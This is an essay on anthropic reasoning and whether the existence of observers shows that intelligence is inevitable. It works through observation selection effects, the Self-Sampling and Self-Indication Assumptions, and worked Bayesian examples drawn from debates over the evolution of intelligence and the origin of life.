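# Can the Existence of Observers Show That Intelligence Is Inevitable?

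## What "inevitable" can mean, and the tools for testing it

Intelligence, meaning the capacity to build science and technology as humans do, is known to have arisen only once, on Earth. Astronomers, biologists and philosophers have argued for decades over what this one case reveals about the rest of the universe. An intuitive answer is that because we are here, something like us had to appear, at least on a planet like ours. Estimates of how many civilizations share the galaxy depend on whether that inference is sound. So does an argument about machines that Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*: if blind evolution could produce human minds, engineers should be able to do so too.

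Whether intelligence is inevitable depends partly on how it is defined. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) points out that "intelligence" has no standard meaning. Some researchers searching for extraterrestrials have defined it as building radio telescopes. A looser definition that included tool-using crows and octopuses would make inevitability much easier to defend.

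### Four claims under one word

In the weakest sense, calling intelligence "inevitable" means only that it is possible under the laws of physics and chemistry. Our existence proves that it is possible, but not that it was likely. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards is possible, though the odds against it are about 8 × 10^67 to one. The molecular biologist Jacques Monod took a similar view of life as a whole. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* (2024) quotes his description of the biosphere as "compatible with first principles but not deducible from these principles".

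A stronger claim is that intelligence is inevitable somewhere, meaning that it is almost certain to arise at least once among all suitable planets, however small the chance on each. This depends on the number of planets as much as on biology, and it can be false even if intelligence is possible. Shulman and Bostrom describe a scenario they call Hard Intelligence, in which evolution needs so much luck that only one living planet in 10^1000 produces human-level minds. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, puts the number of stars in the visible universe at about 5 × 10^22. If every one of them had a living planet, the expected number of intelligent species would still be only 5 × 10^-978. Intelligence would be almost certain to arise somewhere only if the universe were vastly larger than the part we can see.

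Most people who call intelligence inevitable mean that it is locally inevitable, or almost certain to arise on any one planet that meets stated conditions. Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist at Cambridge, defends a claim of this kind. According to the University of Cambridge's account of his book *The Runes of Evolution*, he argues that beings resembling humans should have evolved on other Earth-like planets. This is a strong claim, because intelligence that appeared on 60 percent of such planets would be common but not inevitable.

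A final claim is that intelligence would evolve again on Earth if humans vanished. Local inevitability does not guarantee this, because it concerns a young planet with its whole future ahead of it, while Earth today has roughly a billion habitable years left by Mills and colleagues' estimate.

None of these claims requires a view on whether the universe is deterministic. *Contingentism and Inevitabilism in History of Science*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, treats the question of whether we were bound to end up here as one about whether all or most possible paths converge on the present outcome. *Historical contingency* (Ben-Menahem, 1997) treats contingency and necessity as matters of degree. The more sensitive an outcome is to initial conditions, the more contingent and less necessary it is. On this view, a deterministic history can still be highly contingent if a slightly different start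 would have led to a different outcome.

### Evidence that reaches only observers

In 1936 an American magazine, the *Literary Digest*, used a poll to predict that the Republican, Alf Landon, would easily win the presidential election. Franklin Roosevelt won by a landslide. Bostrom (2002) explains in *Anthropic Bias* that the magazine had taken its addresses mainly from telephone books and motor vehicle registries, and many of the poorer voters who favoured Roosevelt had neither a phone nor a car. Statisticians call this a selection effect, because the way the magazine gathered its data favoured some answers over others.

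An observation selection effect is a bias of the same family, which arises because evidence can reach us only where someone exists to see it. Bostrom's leading example is the evolution of intelligence. However small the share of Earth-like planets that produce intelligent life, everyone who wonders about it will live on a planet that did, or trace their origin to one. Bostrom imagines a telepathic survey asking every intelligent species in the cosmos whether intelligence evolved on its home planet. All of them would answer yes, whether such planets were common or extremely rare. We could learn how common they were from the survey only by comparing the number of replies with the number of planets.

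Bayes' rule puts numbers on this. It starts from a prior, which is the probability that someone gives a hypothesis before counting the evidence in question. It then asks how many times more probable the evidence is under that hypothesis than under a rival, a figure known as the likelihood ratio. With probabilities written as odds, the rule is a single multiplication:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

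Suppose a pollster in 1936 knows that either two-thirds of voters favour Landon or one-third do, and thinks the two equally likely, so her prior odds are 1 to 1. She picks three voters at random from the whole electorate, and all three name Landon. The probability of that is (2/3)^3, or 8/27, if Landon is ahead, and (1/3)^3, or 1/27, if he is behind, so the likelihood ratio is 8. Her new odds are 8 to 1 in favour of a Landon lead, a probability of about 89 percent. The new odds also depend on the prior odds, so a colleague who began at 8 to 1 against a Landon lead would have moved only to even odds on the same replies.

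Now suppose she takes the three names from the telephone book, and two-thirds of phone owners favour Landon whichever way the country leans. Three replies for Landon then have a probability of 8/27 under both hypotheses, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and her probabilities don't change. Even three million replies from phone owners wouldn't change them.

An argument from our existence to the inevitability of intelligence needs a likelihood ratio for "we exist", and philosophers disagree about how to assign one. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal, 2006) criticizes the two best-known rules, the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) and the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA). Under the SSA, you reason as if you were a random draw from the actual observers in some class. Under the SIA, your existence favours hypotheses with more observers.

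### From one planet to ten billion

The gap between "inevitable somewhere" and "locally inevitable" has an exact form. Let p be the per-planet probability, the chance that intelligence arises on one planet that meets the stated conditions, and let N be the number of such planets. Any given planet fails to produce intelligence with probability 1 − p. If what happens on one planet has no influence on the others, two planets both fail with probability (1 − p)^2, and all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N. What remains is the chance of at least one success:

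P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) use this expression in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* to study the abundance of life. *Typicality, Freak Observers and the Anthropic Principle of Existence* (2007) applies it to galaxies instead of planets. When the expected number of successes, N × p, is much smaller than 1, the expression is nearly equal to N × p.

If p is one in a million and N is ten billion, the expected number of planets with intelligence is 10,000. Ten billion is a modest figure chosen for illustration. With Sandberg's count of 2.5 × 10^11 stars in the Milky Way, it amounts to one suitable planet for every 25 stars. The probability that intelligence arises on none of these planets is about e^-10,000, which has more than 4,300 zeros after the decimal point before any other digit, so intelligence is almost certain to appear somewhere. Yet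 the chance that it never arose on a planet picked at random is 999,999 in a million. An inhabitant of one of the 10,000 planets with intelligence would therefore be badly wrong to call it inevitable on planets like their own, even though it was practically inevitable somewhere in the galaxy.

Nobody has measured p, and the chance of at least one success drops quickly from near-certainty as p falls. With N still at ten billion, the chance is 63 percent if p is one in ten billion and 1 percent if p is one in a trillion.

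That ignorance makes the formula easy to misuse. Suppose someone is evenly split between a p of one in a million and a p of one in 10^20. The average is about one in two million, and putting it into the formula gives near-certainty. The right answer is about 50 percent, because if the smaller value is true, all ten billion planets almost surely fail. Having many planets makes up for bad luck on individual planets, but not for an estimate of p that is wrong for all of them.

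### What goes into the conditions

Claims of local inevitability carry a proviso, usually some version of "under the right conditions", and their strength depends on what those conditions include. The economist Ludwig von Mises gave the extreme case in *The Ultimate Foundation of Economic Science*: "All that happens was, under the prevailing conditions, bound to happen." If the conditions include everything happening at the time, any event counts as inevitable.

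In less extreme cases, the effect varies in strength. The invented figures below illustrate this for the same ten billion planets.

| Conditions written into the claim | Planets that meet them | Share that produce intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Rocky, with liquid water | 10,000,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Also: life has begun | 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Also: complex cells have evolved | 100,000 | 1 in 10 |
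| Also: sociable, talking toolmakers have evolved | 10,100 | 99 in 100 |

In every row the same 10,000 planets end up with intelligence. Someone who reads only the last row could fairly call intelligence inevitable under the stated conditions, while someone who reads only the top row could call it a million-to-one accident. The rows are connected by what Brewer and colleagues call the chain-product rule, which says that the chance of intelligence on a watery planet equals the chance that the extra conditions arise there multiplied by the chance of intelligence once they have. Its best-known use in astronomy is the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilizations by multiplying a series of such fractions. Each new condition in the table moves some improbability from the last column to the middle one. Adding more of Earth's history to the conditions makes the claim that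 intelligence is inevitable safer, but the claim then applies to fewer planets other than Earth.

Published claims of inevitability sit at quite different points on such a ladder. Bains and Schulze-Makuch (2016), in *The Cosmic Zoo*, argue for the "(near) inevitability" of complex, macroscopic life, a lower bar than science and technology. They take the origin of life as given and add the condition "given sufficient time and habitat". Conway Morris's earlier book *Life's Solution* is subtitled *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*. According to a review, he holds that our arrival was highly improbable, because life of any kind was improbable, and also highly probable, because intelligence was only a matter of time once life had begun. These claims are compatible because only the second takes the origin of life as given, and only the second is a claim of inevitability.

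The at-least-one formula applies to stretches of time as well as to planets. An evolutionary step with an average wait of 100 billion years is certain to happen eventually if time is unlimited. But a planet can support life of the relevant kind only for a limited period, its habitable lifetime. Mills and colleagues put Earth's at about 5.6 billion years, which gives the same step a chance of only about 5 percent. A claim that intelligence will arise given "sufficient time" therefore needs to specify how much time is sufficient and compare that with how long planets remain habitable.

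Conditions are most informative when an astronomer could check them on a distant planet without knowing how its history turned out. Mass, composition and distance from the star meet that standard, but the presence of a lineage of clever apes does not. Oxygen is a harder case. Mills and colleagues propose that the main evolutionary steps towards humans may each have been fairly likely once the environment allowed them, and that the slow rise of oxygen accounts for much of the delay. They do not go as far as calling *Homo sapiens* inevitable, and they acknowledge that features such as a planet's initial mass and mantle chemistry may be "try-once" steps, which have a single chance to succeed at the start. On a planet with a different make-up, oxygen might build up too late for anything like humans to evolve before the planet became uninhabitable, or never build up at all.

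## What the bare fact that we exist shows

Shulman and Bostrom test how much our existence reveals by comparing Hard Intelligence, their one-in-10^1000 scenario, with Non-hard Intelligence. In Non-hard Intelligence, many simple designs for an intelligent brain work, and a smooth path of small improvements leads evolution from the most primitive nervous systems to minds like ours. Most planets with life end up with human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them.

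Someone who could inspect a large sample of planets with life would soon tell these scenarios apart, but a civilization that knows only its own history can't, because it would give the same answer in both, as in Bostrom's telepathic survey.

The problem extends to everything that observers depend on. Shulman and Bostrom list nervous systems, complex cells, the origin of life and even the layout of the Solar System. Even if any of these took extraordinary luck, we would still find it in our past. The problem doesn't arise for traits that observers can do without, such as echolocation. Suppose you are evenly split between two hypotheses: echolocation evolves on every planet that has observers like us, or on only 1 percent of them. Finding echolocating bats on Earth then favours the first hypothesis by 100 to 1, because observers could have found that their planet lacked echolocation, whereas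 they could never have found that it lacked intelligence.

### A floor at 1/N

Our existence does count against hypotheses on which there would probably be no observers. The earlier example of ten billion suitable planets can illustrate this with three possible values of p.

| Chance on each planet (p) | Expected planets with intelligence | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9,000,000,000 | about 1 |
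| 10^-6 | 10,000 | about 1 |
| 10^-12 | 0.01 | about 0.01 |

If someone gives the three values equal probability and then learns only that intelligence exists somewhere among these planets, their probability for one in a trillion drops from 33 percent to about 0.5 percent, and the other two values rise to just under 50 percent each. Intelligence is normal on such planets if p is 0.9 and very rare if p is one in a million, yet the likelihood ratio between these two values differs from 1 only after thousands of decimal places.

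The evidence starts to matter around p = 1/N, here one in ten billion, the value that gave a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Below that, each tenfold drop in p makes our existence about ten times less probable. This counts against very low values of p but doesn't rule them out, because a strong enough prior can outweigh it. Someone who initially thought one in a trillion was 1,000 times more likely to be the true value than one in a million would still think it about 10 times more likely after taking our existence into account.

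Baak and Snoek (2026), in *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, apply this reasoning to the observable universe. They start from Frank and Sullivan's 2016 figure of 2.5 × 10^-24 for the chance that a planet in a habitable zone ever develops a technological species. If the chance were that small, only one in a hundred reruns of cosmic history would produce any such species, so Baak and Snoek treat the figure as a lower limit at 99 percent confidence. They also set a lower limit of 0.051 on the expected number of civilizations active now in the observable universe, because below that number fewer than 5 percent of reruns would contain even one.

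Baak and Snoek then reconstruct an earlier set of estimates by Sandberg and colleagues, which span many orders of magnitude. In this reconstruction, 26 percent of the estimates imply fewer than one expected civilization in the observable universe. When Baak and Snoek discard the estimates below their limit, the share falls to 2.4 percent, and they conclude that we are probably not alone in the observable universe.

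That conclusion depends on counting only the planets we could in principle see. The edge of the observable universe marks how far light has had time to travel, and we have no reason to think that planets stop there. If the whole universe has a thousand times as many planets, the lower limit on p is a thousand times lower, and many of the rejected estimates become possible again. Even within the observable universe, if p is at its lower limit, the expected number of civilizations is 0.051, and the chance of a second, given one, is only about 2.5 percent. That chance is 42 percent when the expected number is 1.

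If the universe is infinite, our existence sets no lower limit on p. Shulman and Bostrom point out that in a world that is infinite and varied enough, every possible observation is made by someone somewhere. A p of 10^-1000 then guarantees observers as surely as a p of 0.9. So our existence sets a lower limit on N × p, the expected number of successes. That limits p only as far as we know N, and cosmologists don't know whether N is finite.

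### Typical observers on untypical planets

A more familiar argument generalises directly from Earth to other planets. Under the mediocrity principle, also called the Copernican principle, we should assume that Earth is a fairly typical planet. Earth has intelligent life, so intelligent life should be fairly typical too. Cowie (2025), in *Optimism in the Search for Extraterrestrial Life?*, reconstructs the reasoning by comparing Earth to a marble drawn from a bag of unknown mixture. If the marble is red, red is more likely than any other colour to be the most common in the bag.

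Cowie rejects this argument for two reasons, building on a 1993 article by the philosopher Roy Mash. First, the argument proves too much, because the same reasoning would show that shoelaces, which Earth also has, are common in the galaxy. Second, we did not draw Earth at random. Cowie imagines reaching into a bag for a marble that turns red as soon as you touch it, before you can look. You would see red whatever the bag contained. Similarly, we were bound to look out from a planet with intelligent life.

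The idea that we may be typical observers is sound. It is close to the mediocrity principle and easy to confuse with the claim that Earth is a typical planet. About 71 percent of Earth's surface is sea, so a typical spot is under water, even though a typical person is on dry land. Someone who took their own position as a fair sample of the surface would wrongly conclude that the planet was mostly land. In slides on anthropic reasoning, Shulman calls the idea that Earth is a typical planet the "naïve view".

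Discoveries of exoplanets haven't repaired the argument. Astronomers now know that the galaxy has billions of planets, many at a temperature that allows liquid water, and that the chemical elements of life are widespread. Cowie replies that spaghetti bolognese also requires water and those same elements. The presence of necessary ingredients makes a product likely only if little else is needed, and nobody knows how much else life needs. If the chance of life arising on each planet were 1 in 10^1000, life would be extremely unlikely even with a hundred billion planets.

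### Was the early Earth an ordinary sample?

Daniel Whitmire, of the University of Arkansas, thinks the selection effect has misled people about the origin of life. He disputes an argument that the physicist Brandon Carter put in Bayesian form in 1983. The argument uses the existence of life on Earth as evidence to compare two hypotheses: that life starts easily on Earth-like planets, and that it hardly ever does. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where life had started, so Carter gives the evidence a probability of 1 under both hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, which leaves the prior probabilities unchanged.

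Whitmire (2022) argues in *Abiogenesis* that this runs into the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Once we know that something has happened, its probability is 1 under every hypothesis, so Bayes' rule seems to give it no weight as evidence. Whitmire illustrates the absurdity with a coin that has landed heads three times and is either fair or two-headed. If we give the three heads a probability of 1 under both hypotheses because they have already happened, we can't use them to learn which coin it is. The right method is to use the probabilities from before the tosses, which were 1/8 for a fair coin and 1 for a two-headed one. With equal priors, the chance that the coin is fair then falls to 1/9.

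Whitmire applies the same method to a person's own existence. Suppose a couple has an 85 percent chance of conceiving in a year without contraception and a 1 percent chance with it. If you start by assuming your parents were equally likely to have used contraception or not, your existence raises the probability that they didn't to about 99 percent. If you instead set both likelihoods to 1, on the grounds that you exist either way, the probability stays at 50 percent.

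In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) restates the case and corrects the earlier paper, which had put the difference between easy and hard into the priors instead of the likelihoods. He argues that before life began, nothing distinguished Earth from other lifeless Earth-like planets, so what happened here is informative about the rest.

To estimate the probability that life starts easily, he compares the typical wait for life with the time a planet stays habitable. The wait depends on chemistry and the habitable period mostly on the star, so he expects one to be much longer than the other. To check this kind of reasoning, he counts how many of about 3,000 radioactive half-lives fall within a factor of ten of Earth's orbital period, and finds only 38. If the wait is much shorter than the habitable period, life on an Earth-like planet is nearly certain. If the wait is much longer,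 he puts the chance of life below one in ten. With equal priors for the two cases, he gets a probability above 0.91 that life starts easily.

Whitmire is right about the coin. Old evidence can still support a theory, and he can cite Mercury's orbit, whose oddities astronomers had known about for decades before Einstein's theory explained them. But the case for a likelihood ratio of 1 rests on how this planet came to our attention, not on the age of the evidence.

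A lottery example separates the two issues. Suppose a lottery sells ten billion tickets, and either nine in ten win or one in a million wins. Your neighbour buys a ticket and wins. That favours the lottery with more winners by 900,000 to 1, and it still does a year later. Now suppose instead that you read an interview with a winner, by a reporter who interviews only winners. You learn nothing about the odds from it. Considering the ticket's chances before the draw doesn't help, because the reporter was certain to find a winner in either lottery. The ticket was ordinary before the draw, but if it had lost, you would be reading about a different one. In a similar example from Cowie, a surveyor knocks on a hundred doors in Millionaire's Row, finds a hundred lottery winners and concludes that the lottery must be easy to win.

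Earth before life resembles the ticket in the interview. It was an ordinary planet, as Whitmire says, but nobody picked it out in advance to see what would happen. We ask about Earth because observers later appeared on it, and if they had appeared only elsewhere, they would be asking about another planet. Whitmire also mentions hypotheses that our existence plainly counts against, such as that an asteroid destroyed all life on Earth a million years ago. If that had happened, no humans would be here to ask the question, whereas a large enough universe would contain many observers even if Hard Intelligence were true.

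Whitmire's conception example is harder to dismiss, because its inference from a person's own existence is correct. The inference works because couples who use contraception and couples who don't live in the same world, and most children come from couples who don't. If the two kinds of couple are equally common, about 99 people in 100 have parents who weren't using contraception. But whether life starts easily is a fact about all Earth-like planets as a group, so the matching question is whether conception is easy or hard for the human race as a whole. Either way, everyone who asks that question is somebody's child. In the 2025 paper, Whitmire considers that version and again gets 0.91, but only by repeating the disputed step.

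Whitmire could still reply that the winner in the interview can learn about the lottery from her own win, even though her readers can't, and that we are in her position because we are asking about our own planet. But she held a ticket before the draw and would have existed if she had lost. To put ourselves in her position, we have to treat our existence as a chance outcome that might not have happened. Philosophers disagree about whether we can reason this way, both here and in the case of a prisoner who survives a firing squad. If we can, the likelihood ratio between a p of 0.9 and a p of one in a million is 900,000. The expected numbers of civilizations, nine billion and 10,000, have the same ratio, so this reasoning gives the same result as the SIA. Whitmire cites the SIA as a separate and controversial argument for his conclusion, but his own calculation needs it or something equivalent,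 and he can't get that from the problem of old evidence.

### Too improbable to be chance

Another argument for inevitability starts from how unlikely it seems that life arose by chance. Knab's *Origins of Life Research Does Not Rest on a Mistake* cites two estimates of the probability that a self-replicating molecule would form by random mixing on the early Earth. The biochemist Christian de Duve put it below one in 10^300, and Hoyle and Wickramasinghe put it at around one in 10^40,000. Many scientists conclude from such figures that life can't have been an accident and that some natural process must have made it likely. Project Syndicate's *The Origin of Life* (2006) describes the chemistry involved as "bound to occur under prevailing conditions", but adds that the pathways are still unidentified.

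The philosopher Roger White questions this step in *Does origins of life research rest on a mistake?* (2007). He observes that researchers agree on almost nothing except that life did not arise merely by chance, and that they believe this before they have an alternative theory. *Design and life* (2025), a university handout on his paper, explains that an outcome is due to chance in his sense if slightly different conditions beforehand would have led to something significantly different, so a chance outcome can still have causes.

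White uses pebbles on a beach to argue that improbability alone is never enough reason to doubt that something happened by chance. The exact arrangement of haphazardly scattered pebbles is extremely improbable, yet it gives nobody a reason to doubt that they fell that way by chance. Pebbles sorted by size towards the shoreline do give a reason, because waves can sort pebbles, and so do pebbles that form a smiling stick figure, because people like to make pictures. In both cases, a rival explanation makes the pattern more probable than chance does.

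Most scientists set design aside as an explanation of life, which leaves a bias in the laws of nature as the alternative to chance. White sees no reason why blind laws should be biased towards living things in particular. We find life marvellous, but that could influence only an agent. A law could just as well have been biased towards any of the countless lifeless arrangements of the same molecules, so life is no more probable given some unknown bias than it is given chance.

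White therefore denies that the improbability of a chance origin is by itself evidence against one. He doesn't dispute that such an origin would be improbable, and he doesn't rule out a chemical process that made life likely. A chemist who found such a process would have a specific rival to chance and could compare the likelihoods of the two. *Roger White on Origin of Life Explanations 2* (2012), a blog post, gives a contrasting case in which living things regularly emerge from dead matter under predictable conditions, as Aristotle believed they did. A natural bias towards life would then be very likely.

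Readers disagree about whether White goes further. He writes that, unless we suspect a purpose, we should be "quite content" to see life as an extremely improbable "happy accident". Knab takes this as an endorsement of chance and objects that failing to disconfirm a hypothesis doesn't make it probable. He imagines a die with a quintillion sides, formed by blind geological forces. It is either fair or loaded to always land on one number, and he gives each of these quintillion and one possibilities the same prior. If the die lands on 42, it is then a quintillion times more probable that it always lands on 42 than that it is fair.

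The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion comes entirely from the prior, in which the probability of a fair die was one in a quintillion and one. The roll leaves that figure unchanged. Someone who began with a 50 percent probability that the die was fair, and spread the other 50 percent evenly over the ways of loading it, would still think a fair die 50 percent likely after seeing 42. Knab is right that this doesn't establish that the outcome was due to chance. But it supports White's narrower claim that the outcome alone gives no reason to think chance less likely.

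Knab also objects that an unknown bias can make the evidence more probable than chance does if the evidence contains repetition. If a coin's bias could be anything from always tails to always heads, with every value equally likely, the probability that one toss lands heads is 1/2, the same as for a fair coin. The probability of two heads is 1/3, against 1/4 for a fair coin, so the second head is evidence that the coin is biased. Knab argues that self-replicating molecules are like a run of heads because they consist of a few units repeated many times, as in DNA. White had answered a similar suggestion by saying that the parts needed for replication vary in size and structure and form no simple pattern. There is also a selection effect, because if replicators need repeated units, every observer will find repetition in the molecules of their ancestors, however rarely such molecules form.

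Knab himself offers a clearer case, in which an experimenter fills a thousand paper bags with molecules that were common on the early Earth, shakes them, and finds self-replicators in 900. No one should attribute that result to luck. But the experimenter would also see the 100 bags that failed, whereas we have seen only Earth, where life had to arise for us to be here.

Even a proof that life was no fluke would not show that it was inevitable. Cowie notes that a process can be lawful and still be very unlikely to run to completion. American Scientist's *The Origin of Life* makes the stronger claim that the early steps towards life were no more accidental than water flowing downhill. That claim rests on chemistry, and laboratory work can test it without settling what our existence proves.

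## Rival rules for reasoning from your own existence

SIA lets us treat our own existence as a chance outcome, as Whitmire's argument requires, but SSA doesn't. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a numbered room. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You know all this, and you find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

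SSA treats you as a random draw from the people who actually exist. Everyone wakes up in a room whichever way the coin lands, so waking up in one is no evidence about the coin, and the odds start at 1 to 1. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms is evidence for heads, because everyone is in those rooms after heads, but only ten people in a thousand are after tails. The likelihood ratio is 100, which gives heads a probability of 100/101, or about 99 percent.

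SIA adds a first step, in which you multiply the probability of each outcome by the number of people who would then be in your position. Before you see your room number, that is a thousand people for tails and ten for heads, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. The room number then favours heads by 100 to 1, as it does under SSA, so the odds return to even and heads has a probability of 1/2.

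| What you know | Odds of heads under SSA | Odds of heads under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| You are in some room | 1 to 1 | 1 to 100 |
| You are in one of the first ten rooms | 100 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

The rules treat the room number the same way but differ over whether existing is itself evidence of a large population. Suppose God tossed the coin thousands of times and put everyone in the same world. About half the people in low-numbered rooms would be there because of heads, so even SSA would give anyone in those rooms a 1/2 probability of heads. Supporters of SIA see no reason to answer differently after a single toss. Supporters of SSA reply that a single toss creates only one of the two groups, so you can't have been drawn from a mixture of both. Bets don't settle the matter, because the best bet depends on how much each person cares about the others' winnings, a point that anthropic decision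 theory develops.

### Who belongs in the draw

The figure of 100/101 depends on the reference class, the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if the class contains only people who have found themselves in one of the first ten rooms, SSA leaves heads at 1/2, because there are ten such people either way. Suppose instead that tails puts dogs in the other 990 rooms. If dogs belong to the class, finding that you are a human in a low-numbered room favours heads by 100 to 1, but if they don't, it favours neither heads nor tails.

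Philosophers have no agreed principle for choosing the right reference class, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Neal considers it fatal to SSA. He argues that a prior at least expresses a belief about the world, whereas a choice of reference class expresses an ethical judgement if it expresses anything, so that choice shouldn't affect what anyone believes about a coin.

The problem disappears under SIA. Adding 990 dogs to the class gives it 100 times as many members, which makes tails 100 times more probable, but people in your position then make up only a hundredth of the class, which makes tails 100 times less probable. Neal shows that these effects always cancel, provided the class includes everyone who could have observed what you have.

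### From rooms to planets

Applied to planets, SSA gives the same result as Bostrom's telepathic survey. If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, the likelihood ratio between Hard Intelligence and Non-hard Intelligence is 1, as long as at least one observer exists under each hypothesis.

SIA multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers in our position that it predicts. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about 10^1000 times as many as Hard Intelligence, so the odds shift in its favour by that factor, which almost no other evidence could outweigh. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, everything else we know makes Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times more probable, yet someone who accepts SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) points out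 that a universe with so much intelligent life is hard to reconcile with our seeing no sign of it, unless most of the Great Filter lies after the evolution of intelligence.

Even so, SIA does not simply favour the highest possible p. It counts observers in our position, and intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet. If it usually appeared much sooner, fewer observers would be in that position. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that SIA may therefore favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence takes several billion years and arises "fairly reliably but not always".

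They also consider the possibility that advanced civilizations can run vast numbers of simulated people with our experiences. In that case, SIA makes it very likely that we are simulated. Intelligence then has to be common enough for such civilizations to claim most of the available computing resources, but making it more common than that would add few observers like us. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

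### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom rejects SIA because of a thought experiment he calls the presumptuous philosopher. In Neal's version, cosmologists have two theories that fit the evidence equally well. One predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without doing an experiment, that the first theory is a trillion times more likely. If the cosmologists then run an experiment that gives the wrong answer only once in a million times, and it favours the second theory, the philosopher still thinks the first is a million times more likely.

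Infinite populations make the problems with SIA worse. Shulman and Bostrom note that if you give any probability above zero to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA raises it to 1. SIA also no longer gives a clear result about p. An infinite universe contains infinitely many intelligent species whether p is 0.9 or one in a million, and dividing infinity by infinity gives no likelihood ratio. A supporter of SIA must therefore add a rule for weighing infinite sets of observers, such as counting species per billion suitable planets. This brings the ratio back to 900,000, but the result then depends partly on the added rule.

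Defenders of SIA argue that its rivals have worse consequences. In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) argues that anyone who rejects SIA must accept the doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in human history that there won't be many more people. Suppose humanity will number either 100 billion people in total or 100 quadrillion, and you are among the first 100 billion. Being born that early was certain under the first hypothesis but had a one-in-a-million chance under the second, so without SIA your early birth favours the first by a million to one. SIA cancels this by favouring the second hypothesis by a million to one, because it has a million times as many people.

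To show how strange the doomsday argument is, Adelstein imagines that the only serious threat to humanity is a device that will destroy the world only if a random number between 1 and 50 comes up 47. If survival would bring the total number of people to a million times the number so far, the doomsday argument puts the odds at about 20,000 to 1 in favor of 47, whereas SIA leaves the chance at one in 50. Someone who rejects SIA can avoid this conclusion by excluding future people from the reference class, but Adelstein objects that this is parochial and ignores clearly relevant evidence.

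SSA can also lead to presumptuous conclusions. Neal cites a figure that Earth has about 10^21 times as many bacteria as humans. If the reference class is all intelligent beings, SSA cuts the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of about 10^21, because if they were, you would almost certainly be a bacterium. SIA leaves those odds unchanged.

Another of Neal's replies applies directly to p. In 1983 the astronomer L. S. Marochnik proposed that Earth-like planets can form only in a narrow region of the galaxy. Suppose this region covers 1 percent of the galaxy, and the rival theory is that such planets form everywhere. Before anyone locates the Sun, SIA puts the odds at 100 to 1 against Marochnik's theory, because his theory implies fewer observers. Finding the Sun inside the region brings the odds back to even. Under SSA, the odds start even, and the same discovery makes them 100 to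 1 in favour of Marochnik's theory.

To decide between the two, Neal imagines that a dozen intelligent beings made of plasma live in the atmosphere of every star. Those in the Sun would exist whether or not it had planets, so for them Earth is like the neighbour's lottery ticket in the earlier example. They count an inhabited Earth as evidence against Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, then return to even odds when they learn where the Sun is. They now have the same astronomical data as we do, and their conclusion agrees with SIA. Neal compares them to someone who finds a certain fish in an acidic lake, which alone doesn't show whether the fish lives only in acidic lakes.

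A supporter of SSA can restore agreement by putting humans and star-beings in the same reference class. But the star-beings must then start out favouring Marochnik's theory by 100 to 1, merely because it makes beings like them a larger share of all observers. And if each star had trillions of such beings instead of a dozen, SSA would give humans a different answer about planets. This is a strong argument for SIA when hypotheses differ in how densely observers occur, as hypotheses with different values of p do. Neal has no similar argument for theories that differ in the size of the universe, and says only that the philosopher's conclusion about them is not clearly wrong, because we have no good basis for giving such theories prior probabilities.

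### Even SIA falls short of inevitability

Suppose SIA is correct. If the number of suitable planets is fixed, and we leave aside the complications about timing and simulations, the expected number of observers in our position is proportional to p. SIA therefore multiplies the prior probability of each value of p by p. That almost eliminates tiny values, but it barely separates large ones. It favours p = 1 over p = 0.5 by 2 to 1, and over p = 0.9 by only 10 to 9. Someone who claims that intelligence is locally inevitable has to rule out values like 0.5 and 0.9.

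The outcome depends on the prior. When nobody knows even the rough size of a quantity, a common choice is a log-uniform prior, which gives every tenfold range the same probability, so p is as likely to lie between one in a million and one in 100,000 as between 0.1 and 1. The density of this prior is proportional to 1/p. SIA multiplies it by p, which gives a constant, so every value between 0 and 1 becomes equally likely. The probability that p exceeds 0.001 is then 99.9 percent, but the probability that it exceeds 0.9 is only about 10 percent.

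Splitting p into two steps lowers the second figure. Suppose life arises with one unknown chance and intelligence follows with another, and each chance has its own log-uniform prior. SIA makes both chances uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the probability that their product exceeds 0.9 is only about 0.5 percent.

Other priors favor inevitability much more. In *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?*, Kipping and Lewis (2024) recall a thought experiment by the physicist Edwin Jaynes, who imagined a row of beakers of water and an unknown compound. The compound will probably dissolve in nearly all of them or almost none, because only a delicate balance would make it dissolve in about half. The same reasoning suggests that intelligence arises on nearly all planets of a given kind or almost none. The prior J. B. S. Haldane proposed in 1932, proportional to 1/(p(1 − p)), expresses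 this idea. Multiplying it by p, as SIA does, gives 1/(1 − p), which is concentrated near p = 1.

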